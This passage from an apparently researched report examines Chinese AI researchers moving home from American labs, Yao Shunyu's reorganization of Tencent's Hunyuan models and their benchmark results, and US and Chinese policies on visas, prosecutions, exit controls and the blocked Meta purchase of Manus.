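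That also makes it harder to see family. In late 2025, the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30 percent of what it was before the pandemic. Being close to parents is a common reason for going home, and it was a major reason for the Microsoft engineers in Beijing who turned down transfers abroad in 2024. Others cite both family and the job market, even when they think American research is stronger or complain about the long hours at Chinese companies.

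The other Yao Shunyu, however, stayed in the United States. He wrote that he had left Anthropic partly because its executives had publicly described China as a serious security threat, but he joined Google, another American company. For people already established in the United States, changing employers may be a much easier response to politics than changing countries.

Ten years ago, many researchers who wanted to do the most advanced AI work had little choice but to go to America. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." The student had also heard a rumour that Microsoft's staff in China could not use the same cloud services as those in the United States, and thought it might make more sense to go straight to a Chinese company. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou, which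 could offer Chinese researchers frontier work in their own language, all had recruiting booths at NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025.

Academics told the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding*, that generous funding and well-equipped laboratories drew them to China, especially early in their careers. The Young Thousand Talents programme likewise mostly attracted scientists who did not yet have their own laboratories. Professors with tenure and a large research group in the United States have more to lose by moving.

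All of this evidence has gaps. Many of the people quoted were students who had not yet moved. Those who have moved tend to explain their choice in ways that suit their new employer, and few say what they were offered to stay.

### Why a few people can matter

Few researchers left, but those who did may not be typical, so their departures could still matter. Sheehan and Zhuang note that the ten who went to China tended to have a large influence there. Two of the ten founded companies, compared with three of the 87 who stayed. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 8 percent of the time. Some people also go home in order to start a company, so the higher share of founders does not necessarily mean that those who left were better researchers than those who stayed.

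Larger studies of other fields have found similar patterns. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, counted 31 scientists returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 who returned over the period came from the United States. Between 2003 and 2022, the top performers among Chinese scientists in America became about 3 percentage points more likely to return than weaker ones. The gap is modest and varies by field, but it suggests that China no longer attracts mainly those who could not get good posts abroad. Collaborators in China also did better after the scientists returned, as did colleagues of the Young Thousand Talents recruits.

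One experienced researcher can affect how an AI company spends a large budget. Suppose a company tries ten changes to its training recipe on small models but has enough chips to test only two at full size. A new hire who has seen similar changes fail elsewhere can tell it which eight to drop, saving months without bringing any documents or writing any code. The benefit is greatest where nobody has run such a project before. A company that already has several people with that experience gains much less from another, and for the same reason Google or OpenAI can lose one of them without losing the knowledge.

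Large teams limit this effect because a model can depend on the work of hundreds of people. A new leader from abroad may also make good decisions and still fail to change a large organization. Tencent has hired about 30 people from ByteDance as well as Yao and Tian, so it will be difficult to separate their contributions.

Fewer people may also be moving overall, even though some prominent ones still do. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an extract from an article by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, quotes Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies. Li expects well-connected researchers, founders and executives to keep crossing borders while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. Students and engineers used to carry know-how in both directions by changing jobs.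 If fewer of them do, each senior researcher who still moves becomes a more important source of what the other country's laboratories have learned.

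## What changed at Chinese companies after they hired from American laboratories

The effects of a senior hire are easiest to study at Tencent. It announced Yao Shunyu's appointment on December 17, 2025, and reorganized almost all of its model-building over the next seven months. It also released its 2026 models with open weights, so outsiders could test them. ByteDance hired a more senior researcher, Wu Yonghui, almost a year earlier, but it keeps its main Doubao models closed, and its internal changes are harder to follow.

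### Yao Shunyu's earlier work

Yao grew up in Hefei and studied at Tsinghua in the class Andrew Yao founded. According to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), he started in computer vision, then turned to language. Most language researchers were working with BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Yao chose OpenAI's GPT-2, which writes text from beginning to end, because he thought this was closer to how people think.

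His best-known papers are about language agents. *ReAct* is about how a model combines reasoning and acting, and *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) is about the reasoning itself. A model normally writes out its reasoning in one pass and cannot take back a bad early step. In a tree of thoughts, a program prompts the model for several possible next steps, has it rate how promising each one is, and continues with the best few. If those don't lead to a solution, the program goes back and tries others. In one test, GPT-4 had to make 24 from four numbers. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). GPT-4 solved 4 percent of the puzzles in one pass and 74 percent with the tree.

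Yao also helped create SWE-bench, which became a standard test for coding agents. It gives a model an open-source project's code and a real bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's changes. In the 2023 paper, the best model fixed about 2 percent of the bugs.

He joined OpenAI in June 2024 and helped launch Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. In an April 2025 essay, he argued that AI had reached half-time. Researchers had spent the first half competing to invent better methods, and he thought they should now pay more attention to which problems are worth solving and whether their tests measure anything useful.

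Most of this work is about getting more out of an already pretrained model. At Tencent he also took charge of pretraining, an area where he had little public record.

### New departments and new systems

As chief AI scientist, Yao reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. Tencent also put him in charge of two departments in its engineering group, one that builds large language models and another, AI Infra, that builds the systems that train and run them. The Key Executives, a business news site, reports that Tencent created a department for large-scale data processing at the same time and broke up its old Machine Learning Platform department.

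This put the people who design the models and the people who build the training software under one manager. The accounts of SmolLM3 and GPT-4.5 show how much a large training run depends on that software. A model team that does not control it has to ask another department for every change.

Tencent had started reorganizing before Yao arrived. IMD, a Swiss business school, notes that in May 2025 the company set up separate departments for language models and multimodal models. Tencent had also declared AI a top priority and tripled its capital spending to expand its data centres.

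In February 2026 Tencent began rebuilding its systems for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Tencent (2026) describes the aims of this work rather than the engineering. The models were to be good at a wide range of tasks, and the team was to judge them by more than the standard tests and design them together with the products that would use them.

Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, was more specific in June. GMT8 Press (2026) quotes him as saying that much of the data Tencent had trained on before was "not of high quality" and that Yao had done a lot of early work in response. The claim is plausible, because choosing data is among the jobs that depend most on experience. But Tang was speaking at a Tencent event, in answer to a question about why the company had chosen Yao, so he had good reason to praise Yao.

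Yao also changed how the team measured progress. According to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026), the Hunyuan team stopped trying to rank high on public leaderboards after he took over. In November, users pointed out that the team had not published results on several common tests, including SWE-bench, which Yao had helped create. The team replied that it used newer, harder tests because these were old and scores on them had stopped rising. That fits the argument in Yao's essay, but it makes Tencent's models harder to compare with others.

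On March 20, Tencent told its staff that it was closing its AI Lab, founded in 2016. Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) reports that Tencent kept only a centre for working with universities and moved some researchers to Yao's team. The lab's deputy director, Yu Dong, an early expert in using deep learning for speech recognition, had reportedly left in December, according to Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs*. Tencent might have closed the lab even if it had not hired Yao. ChinaTechNews describes large Chinese companies merging small research teams into their main businesses throughout the year, under pressure to connect research with revenue.

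In July, Tencent merged the two departments that it had separated 14 months earlier and put Yao in charge of the new unit. Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) notes that Tencent had yet to stand out in multimodal AI. Yao then shifted that work from generating content towards understanding context and acting in the world, according to 苗 (2026) in *姚顺雨重整腾讯多模态路线* ("Yao Shunyu Reworks Tencent's Multimodal Direction").

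The reorganization also led some of Tencent's leaders to leave. By the end of November, Pang Tianyu had resigned, and Bo Liefeng, who had run the multimodal department, was in the process of leaving.

### The models

Hunyuan's models now use the name Hy, and Tencent has released each new one first as a preview.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Longest input |
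|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | April 24 | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 tokens |
| Hy3 | July | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 tokens |
| Hy4 preview | August 28 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1 million tokens |
| Hy4 | November 4 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1 million tokens |

Hy3 was smaller than its predecessor, Hy2, which Tencent had released in early December 2025. Hy2 had 406 billion parameters and used 32 billion of them at a time. Any improvement in Hy3 therefore had to come from better data, training or software.

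Tencent's announcement doesn't include the training time for Hy3 preview, but the rebuilding began in February and the model came out on April 24, so the new systems, pretraining and post-training together took less than 12 weeks. Hy4 preview followed 18 weeks later, and the final Hy4 about ten weeks after that.

In June, between the Hy3 preview and the final version, Yao answered complaints that Tencent was behind. *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026) reports that Yao did not expect ChatGPT and Claude Code to be the only hugely popular AI products, because new opportunities would appear.

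Tencent's own tests show its models ahead of Chinese rivals. In one, Tencent had 163 experts judge answers to 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model had written them. Hy4 preview scored 2.99 out of 4, narrowly ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.94 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 2.92, according to The News International's *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (2026). For the final Hy4, 213 finance professionals judged 579 tasks, and Tencent reported 3.04 for Hy4, 2.97 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.68 each for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. The rivals were at a disadvantage in this second test because Tencent had trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of tasks based on real financial work.

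Outside testers have rated Hy4 less favorably. Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) reports results from Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical work. Hy4 scored 59.35 percent, up from 53.21 percent for the preview, and came 13th of 33 models. It came fourth among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. On tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 8 percent for the preview to 39 percent for Hy4.

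The two versions seem to be the same size, so that rise probably came from further training. The preview may also have had an easily fixed fault. Tencent found that it reasoned for too long and checked its work too often, which can stop an agent from finishing (Dotson, 2026, *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*).

Tencent's Hunyuan team acknowledged that a large gap remained between its Hy4 model and the best closed models, according to Caixin's *腾讯发布新模型混元Hy4 首次引入视觉理解能力* (2026).

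### Tencent's gap before and after

A simple way to look for Yao's effect is to compare Tencent's models with the best Chinese model before and after he joined. No single test covers the whole period, so the comparison needs three.

The first is HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, which included GPT-5 and therefore dates from after August 2025. The second is the Intelligence Index, in which the company Artificial Analysis averages the results of about ten tests into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the leading scores for April, and Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)* gives the score for Tencent's model. The summer figures come from *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Reasoning, Max Effort)とHy3*, a page comparing two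 models. The third test, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, has agents do tax work.

| Time | Test | Tencent | Best Chinese model listed | Gap | American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | HKU Business School | Hunyuan-T1, 79 | Doubao 1.5 Pro, 85 | 6 | GPT-5, 91 |
| April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Hy3 preview, 42 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 12 | GPT-5.5, 60 |
| Summer 2026 | Artificial Analysis, revised | Hy3, 41 | Kimi K3, 57 | 16 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 51 |
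| Autumn 2026 | Surge AI | Hy4 preview, 18.3 | GLM-5.3, 21.4 | 3.1 | Gemini 4 Argon, 38.3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna was not OpenAI's strongest model in the summer. The other three American models had the highest scores on their tests.

Point gaps in the table can't be compared directly across tests, because nearly all the models in the Hong Kong test scored between 75 and 91, while the tax scores ran from 0 to 38. The apparent trend, in which Tencent fell further behind for half a year after hiring Yao and then almost caught up, may therefore not be real. The tests also rank models differently. Kimi K3 led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index but scored only 13.4 percent on tax work, below Hy4 preview.

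Even the two Artificial Analysis rows are not directly comparable, because the company changed the tests in its index. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, scored 52 on the earlier version and 44 on the later one. If Tencent's Hy3 preview also lost eight points, it would have scored about 34 on the later version, making the final Hy3 about seven points better than the preview. Tencent's rivals improved faster. With the same adjustment, the best Chinese score rose by about 11 points from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash gained ten points between April and the end of July.

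The index also suggests that Tencent was roughly three months behind DeepSeek. Hy3, released in July, scored between DeepSeek's two April models, which had 40 and 44. The index has since become harder again, and Doubleword's *Hy3-FP8* reports a score of 25.3 for Hy3 on version 4.3.

A more basic weakness than the choice of tests is that the comparison assumes the gap would have stayed the same if Tencent had not hired Yao. Tencent was also hiring engineers, buying chips and training larger models, and its rivals were changing too. The gap to the best model also depends on when rivals release theirs. Kimi K3 appeared in the same month as Hy3, and Tencent would have looked four or five points closer if Moonshot had waited until August, when the best other Chinese models scored about 52.

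### Other causes of Tencent's progress

Tencent also hired engineers from ByteDance. GMT8 Press' *Tencent has recruited several key employees from ByteDance Seed* (2026) names four who had joined by late March and reported directly to Yao. Huang Qi had led a training infrastructure team at Seed, and Yuan Yufeng had led a team working on reinforcement learning algorithms. Xiao Xuefeng, who had run Seed's visual AI platform, became Yao's deputy at AI Infra. They had experience with the kinds of systems that Tencent was rebuilding.

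They arrived about a month before Hy3 preview came out, probably too late to do much for its pretraining, but they had five months to work on Hy4 preview. Tencent's models improved most while both they and Yao were there, so it is hard to separate their effect from Yao's.

Tencent also used more computing power and, according to Caixin, more data. Hy4 used 49 billion parameters for each token, up from 21 billion in Hy3, so it needed about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per token. Good researchers could not replace the chips this required, and Tencent had fewer than it wanted. When users asked whether it could catch up despite American limits on chip sales, the Hunyuan team said it was getting as much as it could out of its existing resources. Tencent has also invested in rivals, including Moonshot AI, and in April it was discussing an investment in DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg.

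Progress across the industry helped every company. In August, Willison (2026) wrote that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. Hy3, with more than ten times as many parameters, had scored 41. Smaller models were improving so quickly that any competent team could expect to have a better model in November than in April. Tencent also used AI for some of the engineering. It says that Hy4, working through a research agent called Hyra 2.0, improved the pretraining software for smaller models with the same design.

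Some of Hy4's most important parts came from DeepSeek's publications. On November 21, Yao and his team spent two hours answering developers' questions on Reddit. 黄 (2026) reports how they chose the model's attention mechanism in *“像赌一把全押”！腾讯姚顺雨团队深夜问答* ("Like Going All In").

The team had two main options for saving memory. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which pick out different information from the earlier text, and in the simplest design each head needs its own keys and values. In grouped query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a layer with 64 heads in groups of eight stores eight sets per token instead of 64. DeepSeek's compressed attention, used in V2 and V3, also saves memory but needs more calculation.

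For the same amount of memory, compressed attention gave Tencent a better model. But the extra calculation caused problems with speculative decoding, a way of speeding up answers in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. The team was undecided for a long time. It finally chose compressed attention because a second DeepSeek method, sparse attention, saved enough arithmetic to make it practical. With sparse attention, the model quickly scores every earlier token, then does the full calculation only for the most relevant ones, perhaps 2,000 in a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

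DeepSeek published its sparse attention method in September 2025, before Tencent announced Yao's appointment, so Tencent could have used it without him. But the paper could not show whether the combination suited Tencent's chips and products, so someone still had to decide that.

Hy4 depended heavily on such decisions. Researchers usually check a design with ablation studies, in which they remove or change one component at a time and compare the results. In the same session, a team member said that Tencent had run few detailed ones before Hy4, so there was a lot of uncertainty at the start. The run went unexpectedly smoothly, and to the team member it felt "like going all in" on a bet and winning. One successful run is not enough to tell whether good judgement or luck explains the result.

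### ByteDance and Alibaba

After about 17 years at Google, Wu Yonghui knew more than Yao about how a frontier laboratory works, but his effect on ByteDance is harder to see because the company was already among the best in China when he arrived in early 2025. It released Doubao 1.5 Pro that January, too soon for him to have contributed much. The model later had the highest score of any Chinese model in the Hong Kong test, with 85 using extended reasoning and 82 without it. Qwen 3's best score was 81.

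ByteDance also had the money and staff to recover from mistakes. The Financial Times reported that it spent about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) on capital investment in 2025, and it had the largest AI staff of China's internet companies. Wu could probably still improve ByteDance's choice of large experiments, but Seed already had many people who had worked on big training runs, so one more experienced person would have made less difference there than at Tencent.

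Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team after Wu arrived, including leaders in training infrastructure and reinforcement learning. The departures may have little to do with Wu, since ChinaTechNews attributes the number to the size of ByteDance's workforce.

Alibaba's Qwen team had done well without a senior hire from an American laboratory. Its technical lead, Lin Junyang, had studied in China. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) names Alibaba and DeepSeek as the companies that had done most to advance China's best models. In early 2026, Zhou Hao came from Google DeepMind to take over Qwen's post-training from Yu Bowen. Yu and Lin Junyang left that year. In August, Lin Wei, the chief architect of the cloud platform on which Alibaba trains models, left after 11 years to start a company.

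There is no good evidence that Zhou's appointment caused any of these departures. But a company that puts an outsider above or in place of the people who built a successful model risks losing them, and Alibaba lost the two people who knew the most about Qwen. Investors valued Lin Junyang's new company at $5 billion in November, according to a headline in TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

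Lin's departure does not seem to have hurt Qwen so far. The 27-billion-parameter model that impressed Willison came out after Lin left, and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 20.3 percent on the tax test, about a point behind GLM-5.3. But both models probably relied heavily on data and software from his time, so the effect of losing him may take longer to appear.

### Companies that rose without such a hire

The open-weight models that beat Hy4 in the Vals AI test came from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu. None of the prominent researchers who left American laboratories for China in 2025 and 2026 had joined any of these companies, though Moonshot's founder had trained in the United States.

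Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the strongest reception of any Chinese model in 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes an observer who thought American laboratories were "clearly worried". Axios also cautioned that the model was only hours old and that early tests might exaggerate its reliability, but weeks later the model led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index.

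Xiaomi, which mainly makes phones, is a closer match for Tencent because it is also a large company that was late to frontier models. In April 2026, its MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model, 12 points ahead of Tencent's Hy3 preview. Xiaomi's best-known recruit was Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek-V2 and joined in late 2025 to lead the model team. Xiaomi may also have gained from hiring an expert, but she came from Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. By 2025, Chinese companies could find people in China who had worked on very good models.

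DeepSeek and Moonshot also have stable teams, whose members remember what failed before, such as data mixtures that did not work and small experiments that gave misleading results. Tencent had to hire people who had this kind of knowledge, and those who came from OpenAI and ByteDance had learned it on different systems.

### How much one senior hire is worth

Yao's judgement is one reason to think he had a large effect. Tencent started its biggest training run with few ablation studies to guide it, and a leader who chooses badly can waste months of work by hundreds of people. Yao also had the authority to act on his judgement because he controlled both the models and the training systems, and Tencent closed or merged the groups that competed with his for staff and chips.

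Yao also attracted others, such as his former colleague Tian Yonglong. According to KrASIA's *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* (2026), Tencent put Tian in charge of research on models that understand both images and text. Some of the ByteDance engineers may also have come because they wanted to work for Yao. If so, part of their contribution is due to him, and a comparison that treats them as a separate cause understates his effect.

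Sceptics can reply that companies hire famous researchers when they have already decided to spend a lot on AI. Tencent had tripled its capital spending and reorganized its AI teams before it announced Yao's appointment. With the same chips and salaries, another capable manager could have closed the AI Lab, hired from ByteDance and adopted DeepSeek's designs. Companies are also most likely to look for a new leader when their models are doing badly, and some recovery usually follows a bad period whoever is in charge. It is similarly hard to tell how much Liang Mong-song contributed at Samsung, which already had the factories and the money when it hired him.

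Both arguments are partly right. The evidence does not show exactly how much each explains, but the time Tencent gained can be roughly estimated. Caixin reports that Tencent has released a major version about every two months since February, so a failed large run might delay it by about two months. If Yao's judgement prevented one or two such failures, Tencent gained two to four months. Better data and earlier recruitment might add another month or two, while losing people like Bo and Pang would reduce the gain.

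This suggests an effect of between zero and about six months, most likely two to four. Zero is possible because Hy3 improved more slowly than its Chinese rivals did between April and July. Much more than six months is unlikely because Hy4 still trailed three Chinese open-weight models in November, after 11 months under Yao. The estimate depends on assumptions about failures that did not happen and so cannot be observed.

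Hy3 was about three months behind DeepSeek in July. Without Yao it might have been six months behind, and a few months matters in this industry. The benefit of such a hire depends on what the company lacks. Tencent had money, chips and hundreds of millions of users, but poor training data and scattered teams, so it had a lot to gain from one person with the authority to fix both. ByteDance had fewer such problems when Wu arrived. DeepSeek and Moonshot already had experienced teams and were short of chips, so they would probably have gained very little from a similar hire.

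## How governments have tried to keep, attract or stop researchers, 2018 to 2026

Governments care where experienced AI researchers go because one of them can save a company months of work. Since 2018 the United States has tried to keep Chinese researchers from taking sensitive knowledge home, and some of its measures have also kept them from coming. China spent decades trying to attract scientists, then in 2026 began to limit foreign travel by its own AI researchers. Most of these measures, and most of the figures on their effects, cover all of science rather than AI alone.

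### Prosecutions in the United States

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors relied on existing laws, and many of their cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or posts. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese descent, according to Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*. In 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases, only about a quarter of which included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets.

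Several of the best-known cases failed, and none of the three described here involved an AI researcher. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, who studied nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. But a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents programme. He was sentenced to the two days he had already spent in prison and six months of house arrest. In 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen.

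The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022, though prosecutors can still bring the same charges. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said the programme had contributed to a perception that prosecutors treated people with ties to China differently.

### American visas and fees

In June 2018 the State Department began giving some Chinese graduate students in robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing one-year visas instead of five-year ones. A student who went home for a holiday after the visa ran out had to apply again and wait for a new security check.

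On May 29, 2020, President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion". This is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian organisations and its armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The proclamation rests on section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets a president suspend the entry of any group of foreigners whose entry the president finds harmful to the national interest. The government does not publish the list of institutions, so applicants may not know whether it covers theirs.

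By September 2020 the State Department had cancelled more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation. CSET estimated that the proclamation would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 new graduate students in science and technology each year. President Biden left it in place, and it has no end date.

Policy since 2025 has been less consistent. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields. Within weeks Trump said that Chinese students were welcome. Kwan reports shorter visas and more refusals for graduate students and researchers in science and engineering. The two countries had already narrowed official cooperation in 2024, when they left AI, quantum technology and semiconductors out of their renewed science and technology agreement.

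Foreign graduates who want to stay and work usually need an H-1B, a visa that employers apply for on behalf of skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump used section 212(f) again to require a $100,000 payment with each new application. The proclamation was due to lapse after 12 months unless he extended it. Stan (2026) reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, published at the end of 2025, that the administration had proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas. A proposed rule takes effect only after the government considers public comments and publishes a final version.

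The 2025 H-1B fee affects AI researchers less than its size suggests. Most H-1B workers are Indian, and only about one in eight is Chinese. The immigration service has also said that the fee does not apply to people already in the country who switch from another visa, which is how most foreign doctoral students at American universities take their first job. Frontier laboratories could afford the fee, given what they pay senior staff. Kwan expects start-ups, universities and research institutes to feel it most.

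### Universities and AI companies

Some American institutions have gone further than the law requires. Staff and students at Purdue University told the campus newspaper in December 2025 that administrators were rejecting Chinese graduate applicants and had withdrawn departments' offers. Earlier that year, members of Congress had pressed Purdue and several other universities about their Chinese students.

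The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other companies were screening staff and recruits more closely because they feared Chinese espionage. Much of this screening is voluntary, but export law requires some of it. If an employer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, American law treats this as an export to China, and the employer may need a licence. Published research is exempt. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 limits screening by forbidding companies to reject applicants for their national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a security clearance.

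### Recruitment by China

After the government stopped publicizing the Thousand Talents programme, the less publicized Qiming plan took over part of its work. Reuters reported in August 2023 that Qiming, under the industry ministry, offered recruits help with buying a home and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). Those bonuses are six to ten times what Young Thousand Talents recruits received. Qiming concentrates on sensitive fields such as semiconductors. The government does not publish recruits' names, so outsiders cannot count them or compare them with people who stayed abroad, as Shi and colleagues did for the earlier programme. Kwan also lists separate city schemes in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

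On October 1, 2025, China introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, who can apply without an employer or other sponsor. Kim describes it in *Coming Home* as a direct competitor to the US H-1B. So far it matters little for the researchers in this history, most of whom are Chinese citizens and need no visa to return.

The K visa could matter more to Chinese-born researchers who became American citizens. China does not recognize dual nationality, so a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one and would return as a foreigner. Song and Guan (2026) add in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that these returnees may need a work or residence permit for a long stay and may have to rearrange property or shares they bought as Chinese citizens. Kwan expects the K visa to make returning easier for this group.

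### Limits on travel by AI staff

China has long controlled foreign travel by executives of state-owned companies and scientists in sensitive fields. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had extended these controls to leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that these staff needed official approval before going abroad. The report, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

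A second Bloomberg report, on September 28, described wider limits. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, some executives at AI and chip companies had learned that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The requirement is not a general travel ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarizing the same report, adds that officials plan to add more people to the list over time.

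The restrictions may lead some researchers to leave China sooner. Bloomberg concluded that ambitious Chinese researchers might have to choose early in their careers between staying and going abroad. The restrictions could also discourage researchers abroad from returning, since someone who leaves California for a leading Chinese laboratory may later need permission to visit former colleagues or children at school in America.

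### The exit rules of September 2026

China's cabinet, the State Council, also issued a general regulation on leaving the country, Order No. 841, on July 31, 2026. It took effect on September 15. Article 4 gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving. The table is based on the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
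|---|---|---|
| Police detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud, or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | No limit given |

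Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far the last of these reaches. Song and Guan argue that officials need an actual violation and may not stop someone from leaving only because of their occupation or employer. The wording of Article 4 favours this reading. CISTEC, a Japanese association that advises exporters on security rules, instead reads the article as a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security, whether or not they have broken a particular export rule.

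The disagreement may matter little in practice, because China already had a broader power. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets State Council departments stop any citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests, even if the citizen has broken no rule. Article 4 would be an awkward way to stop a DeepSeek engineer who has only accepted a job in California, because the engineer has probably broken no export rule yet.

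Article 4 could apply to people who have already shared technology. Song and Guan warn that cloud storage, remote access, portable devices and even conversation might count as transferring controlled technology abroad. They advise companies to review the position of any employee who plans to join a foreign competitor.

Officials must normally tell the person in writing why they have imposed a ban and how to challenge it, but they can skip this if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. AI cases could easily fall within that exception.

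The order alarmed many people with no connection to technology. A Beijing resident quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) said social media was full of warnings about September 15. China's internet regulator replied that the rules targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activity and would not affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

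By autumn 2026, both Order No. 841 and the older power to stop anyone from leaving on security grounds were in force. The evidence for an approval system covering AI staff and their families comes from press reports citing unnamed sources. Article 4 does not mention relatives, so if the reports are right, officials are relying on Article 12(5) or on unpublished instructions.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

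Chinese officials have also reversed the sale of a whole company. Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, in March 2025. That summer the company laid off staff in China and became a Singapore business. Meta bought it on December 29 for about $2 billion.

On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. In March, according to press reports cited by CISTEC, the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. The commission acted under 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment. Kenneth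 Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector.

Undoing the deal took months. Meta cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the sale. According to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026), the founders, including Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, were running the company independently again by September, but its ownership was unsettled and Tencent might become its largest shareholder. It is unclear whether the authorities have lifted the exit restrictions.

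Moving to Singapore had looked like a way for Chinese founders to sell to an American company. The order on Manus made that route much riskier, because the authorities could still act against founders who were in China. It also kept a team experienced in building agents from joining Meta, which had just spent heavily on hiring researchers one at a time.

### The security case for screening

The best evidence for screening in AI is the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. In 2022 and 2023 he copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. He was also setting up an AI company in China, and he wrote in his application to a Shanghai government talent programme that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic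 espionage and theft of trade secrets.

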